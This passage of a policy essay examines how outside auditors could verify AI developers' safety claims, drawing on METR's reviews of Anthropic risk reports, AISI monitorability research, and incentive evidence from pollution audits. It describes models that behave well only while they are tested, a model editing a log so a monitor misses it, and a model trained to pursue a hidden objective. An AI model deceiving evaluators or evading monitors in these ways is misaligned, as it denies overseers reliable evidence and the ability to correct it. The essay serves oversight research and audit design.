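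Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. On this view, outside investigators should spend less time verifying claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists would. This is a fair criticism of audits that try to certify that risk is low, but it doesn't apply to checking whether a company ran a test.

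A regulator could also ask companies to replace judgements such as "our monitoring is effective" with more precise claims, such as "our monitoring catches at least 95 percent of staged sabotage attempts". By the formula financial auditors use, catching 59 out of 59 staged attempts would be enough to support that claim at 95 percent confidence. The auditor would still have to judge whether the staged attempts were as clever as a real one.

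### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these claims for METR in October. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's team got its employee-like access. They had no underlying records to compare with the report, so this was not strictly an audit. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions at the company's request.

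METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. Because the conclusion rests on the models' limited capabilities, it has to be reconsidered whenever the company builds a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

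The doubt about methods is the most important finding for *d*, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. The developer tests the model and finds nothing wrong. If the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

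If the test catches only 20 percent of dangerous models, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2%

The test records look the same whether the remaining risk is 2 percent or 8 percent. The risk depends on how reliably the test catches dangerous models, so an auditor could confirm every line of the records and still not know which figure is right.

A test might miss them if the model recognises it as a test and behaves well until it is over. In March, METR (2026) gave this as a reason to doubt how sensitive Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had been. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations. Tax examiners don't have this problem, because an invoice doesn't change when someone inspects it.

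### What more access revealed

METR had much more access during its 11-week study of Anthropic, which included a review of another section of the August report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and talked to researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

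METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it sounded more certain than the company was. An auditor can find this kind of gap without working out the true figure, by comparing what a company publishes with what its staff wrote privately. The comparison could also help a court decide whether a company made a false statement in good faith. It would help little if staff learned to keep their doubts out of writing, or if they sincerely believed something false.

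More access didn't settle the larger question of how fast AI research was accelerating. Some of the METR team disagreed with its estimate of about twice the earlier pace, and the team wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR said much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If the company's own staff don't know the answer, an auditor can only report the uncertainty.

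### Why AI systems may become harder to audit

An auditor's methods may also get worse over time. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities and reviewed existing research. They looked at five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, the reasoning it writes down as it works, the activity inside its network, the way it stores memories, and training meant to make it honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone acts to preserve them.

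The written reasoning is the easiest of these to understand. If a model writes "I'll edit the log so that the monitor doesn't notice", an auditor can read that sentence a month later. If a future model makes the same decision without writing anything down, the auditor has only the edited log and has to guess why the model edited it. The auditor would then have less evidence, even if the company kept every record the law requires.

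Expert interviews are fairly weak evidence about the future. In December, however, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the institute's own pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are already weakening. If the trend continues, an auditor who does the same work every year will find a shrinking share of the problems.

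Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, and design models so that people can still oversee them. An ordinary audit could establish whether a company has tracked a property, because that is a question of fact. A regulator that relied on written reasoning to investigate incidents would have good reason to check this every year.

Researchers can also measure auditors' skill by planting a problem for them to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The experiment was tiny and the model is now old, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. Regulators could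 run similar exercises before licensing an auditor and repeat them as models change.

### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who recognises a false claim also has to be willing to report it. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

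The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half of them kept the usual system. For the others, they changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose measurements agreed more closely with the back-checks earned more.

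Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. In the back-checks, 59 percent did. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one in eight of the factories that broke the limit. A suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports were therefore mostly due to the terms on which auditors worked, rather than a lack of skill or a few dishonest people.

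The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment without back-checks might have done little if the auditors had just been lazy.

Frontier developers would also mostly choose and pay their own auditors under both Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors would still have their main incentive, which is to be hired again the next year.

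METR has shown that an outside reviewer can criticise a company that gives it access. In May, for instance, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But METR isn't a typical auditor, because the company doesn't pay it for this work. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, though METR approved the final text.

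### The case for private verifiers, and for insurers instead

Supporters of private verification accept that auditors need good incentives. According to AI Frontiers, they cite verifiers' expertise and flexibility, and argue that competition for business should lead verifiers to set better standards and keep them current. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and holds them accountable for results. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot. Certification will make it easier for a company to defend itself in court, but won't fully protect it from lawsuits.

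Competition among verifiers helps when a developer wants to find its own weaknesses, because it will then pay for a demanding verifier. If the developer mainly wants a certificate, it will look for an easy verifier, and competition will reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top-rated bonds turned out to be very risky.

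Under the Gujarat system, private experts would still do the audits, but developers would no longer choose their auditors. A regulator could license several firms, assign them to developers by lot for two or three years at a time, and pay them from a levy on the industry. The draw would have to exclude firms with a conflict of interest, and because so few firms are qualified, there might sometimes be little choice left. Each change of auditor would also lose some knowledge of the company. But these drawbacks seem worth accepting to end a system in which the auditor's income depends on pleasing the company it audits.

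The essay in AI Frontiers argues for making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a dangerous company has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to look hard for problems and to charge risky companies more.

This would make assessors more willing to report bad news, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at finding it. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes, so they would need the same tests that METR doubts. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its capital or a hundred times. Insurance probably suits moderately large accidents better than the worst ones.

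### Paying auditors for what they detect

A regulator could pay auditors a bounty for each false claim they find. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested this idea in *Both eyes open* (2023), using a model in which AI companies and private regulators gradually copy strategies that have worked well for others. They found that bounties can easily fail. If auditors become good at catching unsafe companies, the companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor. The good auditors then find nothing and earn no bounties, so they stop investing in better methods.

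This is close to the paradox of the inspection game, in which successful enforcement removes the reason to enforce. Suppose a careful audit costs an audit firm $2 million more than a superficial one, and the bounty for finding something is $10 million. The careful audit pays for itself only if it has at least a 20 percent chance of finding something, so once fewer than one company in five has something to find, the firm earns more from a superficial audit.

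Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors by default and withholding the payment if the government learns that they missed something they should have found. A careful auditor then earns the same whether or not the company is honest. If the regulator withholds $10 million for a miss, a careful audit still has to improve the auditor's chance of avoiding that loss by at least 20 percentage points to be worth the extra $2 million it costs. But this scheme also lets the regulator make the payment depend on problems it plants itself, so there is something to find even when every company is honest.

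Bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate. The second-year payments in Gujarat avoided this because they rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-check, so an auditor gained nothing by reporting too much pollution. But both that scheme and the one Bova and colleagues prefer depend on someone discovering what the auditor missed. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again, whereas a missed sign of misalignment might not be discovered for years, if ever.

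### Re-checking the auditors' work

Random re-checks would be the most practical of these reforms for AI. A second team would repeat a randomly chosen part of each audit, without the first team knowing which part. It might reopen 60 of the incident files the first team approved, or rerun a test and compare the scores.

How often audits need to be re-checked depends on what the auditor stands to lose. As an invented example, suppose an audit firm would lose $10 million in future profits from a client if it reported a serious problem. If the firm has ten such clients and would lose its licence if caught hiding the problem, hiding it puts $100 million at risk. The firm then does better by reporting the problem if a re-check has at least a 10 percent chance of exposing it, so re-checking one audit in five is enough if re-checks find half of all false reports. A firm with only one client risks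 just the $10 million it would have lost anyway, so the threat of losing its licence deters it only if exposure is certain. With about ten large developers shared among several audit firms, some firms may have only one. Fines, or a ban on the individuals responsible, would help deter those firms.

Re-checks can also give the regulator an estimate of *d*. Suppose one team finds 20 problems at a company, a second team working separately finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the 15 problems that the second team found, so its detection rate is about two-thirds. If it found 20 problems at that rate, there are probably about 30 in total. The two teams found 25 between them, which leaves about five that neither noticed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

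The estimate assumes that a problem one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. But both teams will probably find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate. The IRS has the same difficulty when it compares its examiners, because an account that none of them can find adds nothing to the estimate.

Re-checking an audit can expose an auditor who was careless, lenient or dishonest about facts that a second team can establish. It is much less useful for testing a judgement such as "the risk of a catastrophe is low". If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, two honest teams running similar tests will reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement will make it look more reliable. The second team should therefore use different methods where it can, such as examining the internal workings of a model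 that the first team tested only by talking to it.
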